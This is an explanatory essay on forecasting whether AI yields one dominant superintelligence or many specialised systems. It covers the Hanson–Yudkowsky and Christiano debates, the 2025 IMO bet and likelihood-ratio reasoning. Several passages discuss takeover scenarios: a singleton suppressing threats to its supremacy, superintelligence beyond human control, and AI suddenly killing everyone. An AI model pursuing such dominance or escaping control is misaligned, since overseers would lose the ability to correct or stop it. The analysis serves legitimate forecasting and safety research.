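# Can we tell in advance whether AI will lead to one superintelligence or to many specialised systems?

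## The two worlds and what would count as evidence

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines become more intelligent than people, begin to improve themselves, and carry progress beyond human prediction or control. The central argument for it comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

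In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030 and compared it to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the world. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran these trials faster still would pull ahead of people in the same way that people pulled ahead of animals.

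People now use "singularity" to mean several different things. According to LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted people who use the word into three schools. Ray Kurzweil's school extrapolates exponential trends in technology and predicts a singularity in 2045. Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict the actions of something smarter than themselves, and Good's bases its view on the feedback loop of self-improvement. The question of one AI or many requires a narrower definition, in which the singularity is the world where a general AI improves itself until it becomes a single superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and can solve almost any problem.

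The word "single" does not come from Good, who wrote of the first ultraintelligent machine, or from Vinge, who wrote of superhuman entities in the plural. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one.

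### The argument for an anti-singularity

*The Anti-Singularity*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, describes the opposite world. It starts from Jiayi Weng's proposal to let language models write and rewrite a separate program for each task, in place of the search for one general method of learning. The author hoped the field would not develop this way, and asked what would follow if it did.

In the author's account, the singularity is utopian even when it goes wrong, because one intelligence still orders the whole world. In a stock example of AI risk, a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal turns the whole world into paperclips. Both the hopeful and the fearful versions assume that intelligence is a single measurable quantity with a final form.

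In the anti-singularity this assumption is false. No general intelligence exists, and there is no deeper theory of intelligence to find. The nearest thing to a general problem-solver is natural selection, which works by trial and error. The human mind was suited to survival on Earth about a million years ago, and by some luck it can also make transistors and rockets, but there is much it cannot do. Progress in such a world comes from heuristics, which are procedures that work in a particular setting without a general theory behind them.

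The author offers biology and discrete mathematics as existing examples of this world. Biologists have all of nature to study, and anyone who mastered the subject could become enormously rich, yet progress is slow and results in one area seldom carry over to another. A single failed drug trial can cost a billion dollars. The author explains that people designed computers to be easy to understand, whereas evolution accumulated whatever happened to work. In mathematics, Stephen Wolfram showed that very simple rules can generate very complicated patterns. For many of these rules, the only way to find the outcome is to run them step by step, a property Wolfram called computational irreducibility.

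AI would still be powerful in this world. If trial and error is the best method anyone has, a machine that tries millions of possibilities in the time a person takes to try one has an immense advantage. But people would maintain many AIs, each adapted to its own surroundings, rather than hand their future to one system, and they would have to investigate when one misbehaved. The author expects these AIs to be less dangerous than a superintelligence, because each suits only local circumstances, but harder to predict, because their failures have no simple explanation.

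*The Anti-Singularity* treats which of the two worlds we live in as a fact that people can prepare for but not change. For example, someone who plans to spend all their money before the singularity makes it worthless would regret it if the singularity never came. The post ranks a good singularity as most likely, the anti-singularity second and a bad singularity last. If those are the only possibilities, even a proponent's ranking gives the anti-singularity a probability below one half. The first of the open questions at the end of the post is what metrics could show in advance which world we are in.

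### Four claims in one

An indicator, something observable before the outcome that might show which world we are in, has to bear on a definite claim. The anti-singularity contains at least four:

- No general intelligence exists.
- No single system comes to dominate.
- Hard domains yield only to trial and error.
- Humans keep the supervising role.

The author presents them as one picture, but any of them could be true while others are false.

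The denial of general intelligence depends on what "general" means. One commenter on *The Anti-Singularity* objected that humans are general intelligences, and that AI progress would have to stop almost immediately for AI to fall short of human level. The author answered that human-level intelligence is obviously possible, but that in the anti-singularity no intelligence counts as general, including ours, and superintelligence cannot exist. This answers the objection but makes the position harder to test, because an AI that equalled people at every task would fit both worlds. Only performance far above human level across a wide range of work could distinguish them, and a forecaster would like to know the answer before then.

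The author and Good also set different standards for superintelligence. The author's version can solve any conceivable problem, while Good's machine only has to surpass people. If some processes have no shortcut, nothing can meet the author's standard, and the anti-singularity is true almost by definition. But a machine might still far exceed Good's standard, and most people who hope for or fear superintelligence would then conclude that it had arrived.

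An intelligence explosion would not necessarily leave one system dominant. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes an explosion in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines, and several rival lines of machines could fit that description. Self-improvement might also slow down. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis depends on undersupported assumptions about growth. His objection could succeed even if general intelligence exists, so evidence for slow growth would count against a singularity but would not support a world of specialists.

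One power could also come to dominate without any superintelligence. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship as a possible singleton, and lists surveillance and reliable lie detection among technologies that might help create one. A government with enough narrow AIs could rule the world even if everything the author believes about intelligence is correct.

The need for trial and error does not determine whether one AI or many would do it. A commenter pointed out that one species, humans, does both biology and discrete mathematics. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is itself better. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. An AI whose only advantage was faster experiment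 would be superhuman in the weak sense, but it could still be a single AI that works in every field.

The role of gardener doesn't follow from the rest either, because who supervises whom is an open question in both worlds. If specialised AIs make millions of attempts for each human one, people can inspect only a tiny share of the AIs' work, however narrow each AI is. Good's proviso about docility allows for a superintelligence that people control, but Vinge thought this hopeless, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

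The assertion that nobody can influence the outcome applies to only some of these claims. Whether general intelligence is possible and whether a process has a shortcut may well be facts of nature, but whether one system dominates depends partly on what people do. Bostrom thinks that a catastrophe could speed the formation of a singleton, that wide use of cryptography could hinder some kinds of singleton, and that deliberate resistance could make one less likely. An indicator of dominance will therefore reflect law and commerce as well as the nature of intelligence, and what it shows can reverse.

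### One superintelligence running many narrow systems

The commenters on *The Anti-Singularity* objected most to its inference that because science needs trial and error, it needs human gardeners to run the search. One commenter accepted most of the premises, agreeing that living things have a great deal of complexity that no theory will simplify. Even a superintelligence therefore could not study biology and then produce a drug for immortality at the first attempt. It would have to sample a very large space of possibilities and occasionally learn something that narrowed the search. But the commenter saw no reason for humans to run that search, since a superintelligence could build narrow AIs itself if they are the best means of doing science. The author's opening example, a program for the video game Doom, was already the work of an AI. A superintelligence might need only slightly fewer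 trials than people do, but it would still win by thinking faster and working around the clock. In the commenter's view, the anti-singularity leads to the same outcome as the singularity, only more slowly.

Another commenter asked whether a high-level AI bureaucracy could regulate the creation and behaviour of task-specific AIs. From outside, the system would look like one general AI with its own goals. The author replied that an AI bureaucracy would have every problem of a modern human one: confusion, error, and conflicting goals between layers of management. The author also thought it would be far less efficient than a swarm of simpler agents that act on local information and trade in markets. A commenter replied that the swarm would be Moloch, the forum's nickname for destructive competition that no participant wants, and would consume human resources.

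Bostrom had answered the point about bureaucracy two decades earlier. He accepted that some singletons would be rigid, unimaginative and inefficient, but thought others might not be. A superintelligent singleton could enforce only background conditions, almost undetectably in daily life, while the agents inside it pursued their own different goals. It might even use evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select competing solutions, to increase the diversity within its borders. Such an AI could run the market that the author prefers to a bureaucracy. The author's reply therefore works against a manager that directs every agent, but has little force against one that sets the rules and otherwise leaves agents alone. Efficiency is also a poor test of power, since a wasteful authority can last as long as it can stop its challengers.

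The author could make a better defence. If no general intelligence exists, then no system can be a general manager either. The coordinator would be one more heuristic, adapted to past kinds of coordination, and it would fail when conditions changed. This position is consistent, and it narrows the dispute to whether building, testing and replacing specialists is a single skill that carries over from one domain to the next, which researchers could investigate. If it is, an AI with that skill is general in every way that matters, even though each specialist it builds is narrow. Otherwise, every new domain will need its own builders as well as its own specialists.

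Until somebody settles that, the mixed case makes many of the obvious indicators unreliable. Suppose that specialised programs spread through industry, that each outperforms a general model in its own field, and that medical research still takes years of experiments. The anti-singularity predicts all this, but we would see the same things if one superintelligence built the programs and ordered the experiments. Counting the specialised systems in use therefore can't distinguish the two cases. It would be more useful to find out whether the same AI could produce such systems for an unfamiliar field, and how much human work each of them took.

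### How far an observation should move belief

The standard measure of an indicator's worth is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation in one world divided by its probability in the other. By Bayes' theorem, anyone who makes the observation should multiply their odds by this number:

odds after = odds before × P(observation, given the singularity) ÷ P(observation, given the anti-singularity)

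An observation that is nearly certain in the singularity may be useless as evidence, because it may be nearly certain in the anti-singularity too. Suppose a person starts at 50% for each world, and consider two invented indicators, both more probable in the singularity.

| | Common indicator | Rare indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the singularity | 80% | 20% |
| Probability in the anti-singularity | 60% | 2% |
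| Likelihood ratio | 1.33 | 10 |
| Belief in the singularity if it appears | 57% | 91% |
| Belief in the singularity if it does not appear | 33% | 45% |

Seeing the common indicator moves belief by only seven percentage points, though it feels like a confirmed prediction because a believer in the singularity expected it with 80% confidence. The rare indicator, which the believer thought would probably not appear, moves belief to 91%. But from even odds, the chance of seeing it is only 11%. In the other 89% of cases belief slips from 50% to 45%, so a forecaster who watches only for decisive signs should expect to learn very little most of the time.

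Vinge drew up an early set of indicators in 1993, but several are weak when judged by the ratio. He expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster, as the singularity approached. A world of many specialised AIs would also automate skilled work, so the ratio for automation is probably close to one. Vinge also suggested that if no singularity were coming, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. This is a better indicator, because a failure to automate design would break the loop on which Good's argument depends. But while a levelling-off would count against the singularity, continued growth would be only weak evidence for it, since narrow design tools might be enough to keep hardware improving. He expected the final event to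 come faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps surprising even the researchers who caused it, in which case the most informative signs will appear last.

The mixed case, in which a superintelligence builds specialists, makes the success of specialised programs weaker evidence for the anti-singularity. Suppose specialised programs outperform general models in most industries, and that this has a 90% probability in the anti-singularity but only 20% in a singularity where one AI does all the work itself. If these were the only two possibilities, the observation would raise belief in the anti-singularity from 50% to 82%. But if the mixed case accounts for three quarters of the singularity's probability, and the observation has an 80% probability there, its average probability across both versions of the singularity is 65%. It then raises belief in the anti-singularity only to 58%.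 The figures are made up, but in general, the more ways an observation could arise under a theory, the less it counts against that theory.

The ratios of several weak indicators can be multiplied together only if the indicators are independent of one another within each world. Indicators of AI progress rarely meet this condition, because most of them depend on the same few models, trained with the same growing supply of computing power. One improved model can therefore raise many scores at once in either world. Five results like the common indicator in the table would raise belief from 50% to 81% if they were independent, but only to 57% if they always came together, because they would then count as a single observation.

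Most real cases fall in between, and the correct procedure is to ask how probable the second result is in each world given the first. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of two tests in the singularity and a 60% chance in the anti-singularity, when each test is taken alone. Once it has passed the first, its chance of passing the second is 95% in the singularity and 90% in the anti-singularity. The probability of passing both is then 76% in the singularity and 54% in the anti-singularity, which raises belief in the singularity from 50% to 58%. Treating the tests as independent would have given 64%. The second test added about one percentage point, and a third of the same kind would add less. The exception is when the two worlds differ over whether scores should rise together at all, because the joint movement is then itself an indicator with its own likelihood ratio.

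## The disputes between Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their main subject was whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Their posts later filled most of a 730-page e-book. According to the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013), Hanson thought an intelligence explosion quite unlikely, while Yudkowsky thought it reasonably likely unless civilisation collapsed first. Both accepted that they might be wrong.

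Hanson expected AI to advance much as other industries do. Yudkowsky (2017) recalled in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that Hanson doubted whether a system's overall design, or "architecture", mattered much compared with the knowledge people accumulate in each field. Specialised companies would build special-purpose components and sell them to one another. Any team that wanted to adapt AI to a new field would need many of these, so no team could get far ahead of the rest. This resembles the anti-singularity, but Hanson did not deny that general AI was possible. He agreed that an economy run on AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else put together.

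Yudkowsky replied with the example of humans and chimpanzees. He thought human brains had a better architecture, and that this mattered a great deal. Hanson saw the better architecture as a one-time gain, which mattered because it let people pass on knowledge and build up a culture. But most of Yudkowsky's case concerned what would happen once an AI could improve the process that had produced it.

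Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how uneven, or "lumpy", innovation should be. In *How Different AGI Software*, a post that followed an argument about Go programs, Hanson accepts that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference to a product. But he thinks large lumps are rare, that most value comes from many small ones, and that most innovation comes from detailed practice rather than targeted research. His view implies that AI progress should consist mainly of modest gains by many teams, while Yudkowsky's implies that a few ideas should account for much of the progress and that ability should sometimes rise abruptly in many fields at once.

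Hanson and Yudkowsky also differ on how much AI systems will borrow from one another. Hanson's argument implies that the best systems will contain components and knowledge from many sources, and that a team working alone will fall behind. Yudkowsky thought that one laboratory with a better design could do without most of what other people had built. Both differences are observable, but neither side had said how large a lump, or how much borrowing, would count against its view.

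### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions, while AlphaGo Zero used one network for both. It used no hand-designed features and studied no human games. After three days of playing against itself it was better than any human, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo. The finished program played its matches on four of Google's specialised AI chips.

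Yudkowsky counted DeepMind's results in Go as evidence against Hanson. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got better results after discarding all of it. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to mean that this kind of knowledge would prevent AI from making rapid gains. DeepMind had also taken the lead without relying on a market in components. Yudkowsky thought that if other companies could not build the same program, it was because Google had chips they lacked or because DeepMind was unusually good at applying ideas that were already public. Go programs had also improved quickly, going within about two years from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than human players, without improving their own design.

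Hanson answered that the dispute was about the abilities of one system relative to the rest of the world, across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting statistical models, yet these tools had not added up to anything like a general AI. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and Hanson doubted that it was the last one needed, or even close to the last. Most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, such as the human brain, and conceded that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

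Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed game, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. He answered that people had still needed centuries to learn it. Hanson's side could still claim that the wider world contains facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that thinks extremely fast. Yudkowsky suggested writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it. *The Anti-Singularity* makes nearly the same claim, that progress in hard domains comes only through trial and error.

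Both men could fit AlphaGo's success to their theories because neither had said beforehand how probable it was. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted it, and that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. Even so, if the success had a probability of 10% on Yudkowsky's view and 5% on Hanson's, it would raise the probability of Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 67%. But Hanson expected people to keep finding powerful tools for narrow tasks, so he could also have given it 10%, and then it would not have favoured either view. The two men were in effect disagreeing about how probable the success was on Hanson's view, and they were choosing that probability after seeing the result.

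The result also doesn't clearly favour either the singularity or the anti-singularity. DeepMind's method was simple and used almost no knowledge of Go, as believers in general intelligence would hope. But the finished program could only play Go, and it had learned by trying a huge number of moves, which is how *The Anti-Singularity* predicts machines will succeed. It matters more whether the same simple methods go on to work across many fields. One reader who leaned towards Hanson told him they would change their mind if there were a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

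By 2021 Yudkowsky had declared that Hanson's expectation of domain-specific progress was refuted by GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a wide variety of tasks after training mainly to predict text. Language models are much better evidence on this point than AlphaGo Zero, because they are broad as well as strong. They are strong evidence against the idea that each field needs its own hand-built components. They are weaker evidence that one team will get far ahead of the others, since any competitor who can afford the computers can also use a simple design that improves with more computing power.

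### A measure of slow takeoff

Another opponent of Yudkowsky's, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, agreed that AI would eventually transform the world but expected the change to be more gradual. People in this field use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having a small influence to an overwhelming one. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

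Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano estimated that the world economy was growing by 3% or 4% a year in 2021, which doubles output about every twenty years. So "slow" here means several times faster than anything in living memory. The research project AI Impacts contrasts this with Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts for decades or centuries and a fast one for minutes to days. It also looked for times when world output had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found a probable case somewhere between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC.

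The indicator would arrive very late. Suppose world growth starts at 4% a year and the rate rises by half every year, to 6%, 9% and so on. The first four-year doubling would end early in the seventh year, when growth was already above 30%. The first one-year doubling would end almost three years after that. A government that waited for the four-year doubling before deciding that takeoff was under way would have missed most of the time available to prepare. Confirming a fast takeoff would take even longer, because it requires a one-year doubling to have happened.

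World output is also an indirect measure of AI. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI-driven part starts very small, it can grow for years with little effect on total output and then quickly come to dominate the economy. The takeoff would look fast in the output figures even though the technology had developed slowly.

Yudkowsky rejected the measure for a different reason. In a written discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether powerful AI would show up in economic statistics before it was too late. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought law and bureaucracy limit growth more than a shortage of cleverness does. For instance, researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it. Christiano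 answered that factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment had plenty of room for improvement, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse to build them.

If Yudkowsky is right, people would see ordinary growth before the singularity. They might also see it in an anti-singularity, where specialised AIs make steady but unspectacular progress. Many years of ordinary growth would therefore do little to show which of the two to expect. Very fast growth would be more informative about Yudkowsky's theory, but it would not prove that one AI was responsible, since many productive specialised systems might also double world output in four years. Christiano's definition specifies the pace of change but not how many systems cause it.

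### The search for a bet

The 2021 discussion began on 14 September, when Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay. Yudkowsky had often claimed that events took people who believed in smooth progress by surprise. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky could not take credit for this without predicting something in advance, and offered to bet on developments up to 2025. The two spent much of the evening trying to find something to bet on.

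They first tried to bet on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly and at a surprisingly high level. Christiano saw it as a weak early demonstration of a technology that would improve smoothly, and guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. If Christiano predicted a specific path, Yudkowsky was willing to consider betting on "literally anything else", but Christiano did not want to lose merely because a product failed to sell. Yudkowsky also pointed out that competition might keep earnings low however useful the technology became.

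Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was another candidate. Yudkowsky asked how the company could charge ten times its costs if markets were as competitive as Christiano believed. Christiano predicted that the markup would shrink and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that he had made the same bet the year before and lost, because Nvidia had risen by 70% and the chip companies he held instead by 50%. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast, though he thought Christiano would deserve credit for beating the market. The prediction was therefore a fair test of Christiano's judgement, but it could do little to show which theory was right.

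Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed economic growth of 10% a year. Yudkowsky agreed that AI-driven growth at this rate would look like the start of the world Christiano described, but his own theory did not rule it out. Christiano also noted that Yudkowsky could not win such a bet until the world ended. The best evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be the discovery of what he called the core of generality, a design that would let a system master many fields at once, and he expected disaster to follow soon afterwards. Christiano was willing to accept that their central disagreement had no observable consequences before then, but he thought that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim that his worldview had a good record of prediction.

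The underlying disagreement was about how much effect early versions of a technology have. Christiano argued that if an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful in a day, an earlier AI could have done it in a month, and people would already have built and used that one. Yudkowsky compared AI to a nuclear pile, in which a tiny increase in the number of neutrons released by each reaction can make the pile run away instead of dying down. An almost finished design might therefore have almost no effect on the world. The nuclear example shows that small technical changes can have large consequences, but not whether AI has such a threshold. If it does, the world would look ordinary until somebody crossed it.

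In a later conversation in the same series, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI forecasting, discussed how to measure the disagreement more systematically. Cotra proposed choosing a set of performance tests and betting on how many would improve faster than past trends implied over the next two or three years. Yudkowsky was pessimistic because he and Christiano would both base their estimates on the existing trends. For example, if AI had been taking less and less time to go from human to superhuman performance, each would say the trend fit his own view. Yudkowsky also expected benchmark scores to follow their trends for a while because developers deliberately improve them. He thought people's own sense of a model's intelligence would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on.

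Before making this proposal, Cotra had clarified which trends Christiano expected to be smooth. He expected smooth progress in quantities that many people are already working hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but did not expect the same smoothness in quantities that few people care about. The first aeroplane, for example, was a leap in powered flight but did not immediately make travel cheaper. This distinction makes his theory more precise, but it also excludes many dramatic results from the evidence. Christiano similarly attributed the jump in Go ability to a large laboratory entering a field previously led by individual programmers.

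The participants also returned to how lumpy innovation is. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that past technologies, including computer science, had mostly advanced through many contributions whose effects averaged out, so a huge leap from a single algorithm would be an extra coincidence on top of an intelligence explosion. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, replied that ships and bridges were very weak evidence about AI compared with the enormous impact of human intelligence. Neither body of evidence is decisive, because few of the many past technologies resemble a mind, and human evolution, though a much closer comparison, is a single case.

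### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one disagreement that events could settle. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students try to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded the forecasts they had made in November 2021. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% probability to an AI being able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem of any one contest, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

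Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, which makes the arithmetic simple.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | 2 in favour of Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 in favour of Christiano |

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters would move to 67% confidence in Yudkowsky after a gold medal, or to 52% confidence in Christiano without one. Christiano expressed this in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky would gain one bit from a gold medal, and Christiano an eighth of a bit from its absence. The gains were unequal because both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so its absence would surprise neither.

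Christiano also wrote down how the result would change his beliefs. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. These are likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. Stating the changes in advance prevented him from deciding later that the result was irrelevant, which is what had gone wrong with AlphaGo Zero.

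Christiano did not think the bet tested much of the underlying dispute. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, few people had invested in the problem, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. When a commenter objected to giving Yudkowsky twice as much weight after a win, Christiano agreed that this could be too much. The bet compared two people who had each thought about the question for a few hours, and he would have preferred a larger collection of bets. They had also looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

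In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, reports that each company's model solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, so Yudkowsky earned one bit under the terms he had set, and a prediction market on the bet paid out accordingly.

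Mowshowitz thought the outcome less clear than this suggests. Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved it (problem 6). In 2022 he had written that a gold medal without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction as one with it, but by less. Shortly before the contest, in a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he admitted that AI progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That is arguably more important than the medal, since it reflects four years of results rather than a single exam.

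The result owed a good deal to luck in which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team. Chen rated the five problems that AI solved between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, a level that only two other Olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Most years have two hard problems, but 2025 had one. The five solved problems were too easy to reveal much new ability, since an AI had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and the sixth was too hard. With a more typical set of problems, the same models might have solved only four and missed the gold medal, in which case Christiano would have won.

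A more basic limitation of the bet, for the question of one AI or many, was that any AI could win it, including a program that could only prove theorems. Christiano had thought a specialised theorem prover was the most likely route to gold, and that a language model was very unlikely to be able to solve hard combinatorics problems. The winners in 2025 were language models, built with methods that their developers described as general. The success of such systems is potentially better evidence about general intelligence than the medal alone, but neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had stated a probability for it.

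### The "no fire alarm" argument

A week before he wrote about AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat with a student and ignored it, only 10% did. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm mainly serves to make it socially acceptable to react, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argued that general AI would have no such alarm, because no event before its arrival would lead respectable people to all agree that it was close.

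Yudkowsky argued partly from history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. The physicist Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility in 1939, then supervised the first one in 1942. Yudkowsky reasoned that if even the inventors could not tell how close they were, outsiders had little chance. He added that researchers judge the distance to general AI by how difficult their work feels with present tools, and that it may keep feeling difficult until shortly before they succeed.

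He also described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. The experts had been happy to say that general AI was decades away, but they met this question with a long silence. One answer was that a robot would not empty a dishwasher without breaking any dishes, and another was that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The experts were apparently confident about the distant future but much less so about the next two years, although people can check only near-term forecasts in time.

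The essay claims that there will be no good evidence in advance, and that whatever evidence there is will not persuade everyone. The historical cases support the first claim only weakly, because Yudkowsky picked inventions that had surprised their inventors and did not count those that arrived on schedule. The second claim could be true even if good evidence exists. Yudkowsky himself treated AlphaGo Zero as evidence within days of arguing that there would be no alarm, which was consistent because he did not expect it to persuade everyone. An indicator with a likelihood ratio of ten might be very useful to a careful forecaster and still not persuade the public.

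Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that people do not need a single unmistakable signal before they act. Evidence can build up gradually, and open discussion of a danger can make concern about it less embarrassing. Christiano's theory of slow takeoff suggests another reply, that changes in the economy would provide the warning. He told Yudkowsky he expected that, before AI transformed the world, companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, investors would bid up the value of AI firms, and chip manufacturing would expand enormously.

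Yudkowsky did not think signs like these would settle the matter. He pointed out that the values of Tesla and Bitcoin had also soared without much effect on housing or steel production. He thought the response to Covid-19 had already shown that government regulators keep to their usual slow pace even in an obvious emergency. When asked what the world would look like as AI began to seem out of control, he said people would glance around nervously and privately wonder whether he had been right. Because none of them could say so publicly, each would conclude that they must be mistaken.

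## Structured searches for questions that separate rival forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet in a few conversations, and the one they found covered little of their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run the same kind of search as an organised project, with paid participants and a formula for scoring each candidate question. Its two studies were about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, not whether one AI will dominate or many specialised systems will share the work. But the scoring method suits any long-range dispute, and the results give some idea of how useful a good question can be.

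### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to decide what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It followed a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 0.38%. Some readers of the results suspected that the two groups had not talked for long enough, or that the superforecasters had not taken in the arguments.

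The Institute therefore recruited 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, many of them safety researchers. Both groups forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

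The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the response of politicians and the public to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

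Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change someone's view of the larger question. The researchers chose 33 for participants to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. All but one would have an answer by around 2030. For each crux, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

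### Value of information

The value of information measures how far a person expects the answer to a question to move their belief. It takes the distance between the belief after each answer and the belief now, and averages the two distances according to how probable the person thinks each answer is. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no event, the divergence of a new belief *q* from an old belief *p*, in bits, is

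D(q, p) = q × log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

and the value of information is

P(yes) × D(belief after yes, belief now) + P(no) × D(belief after no, belief now)

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good crux for a concerned participant who sees a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. The participant's probability of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

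| Answer | Probability | Belief afterwards | Divergence from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.178 bits |
| No | 80% | 29.7% | 0.008 bits |

The weighted average is about 0.04 bits, most of which comes from the less likely answer. The most any question can be worth to this person is 0.81 bits, the value of learning whether the catastrophe happens, so the crux is worth about 5% of the maximum.

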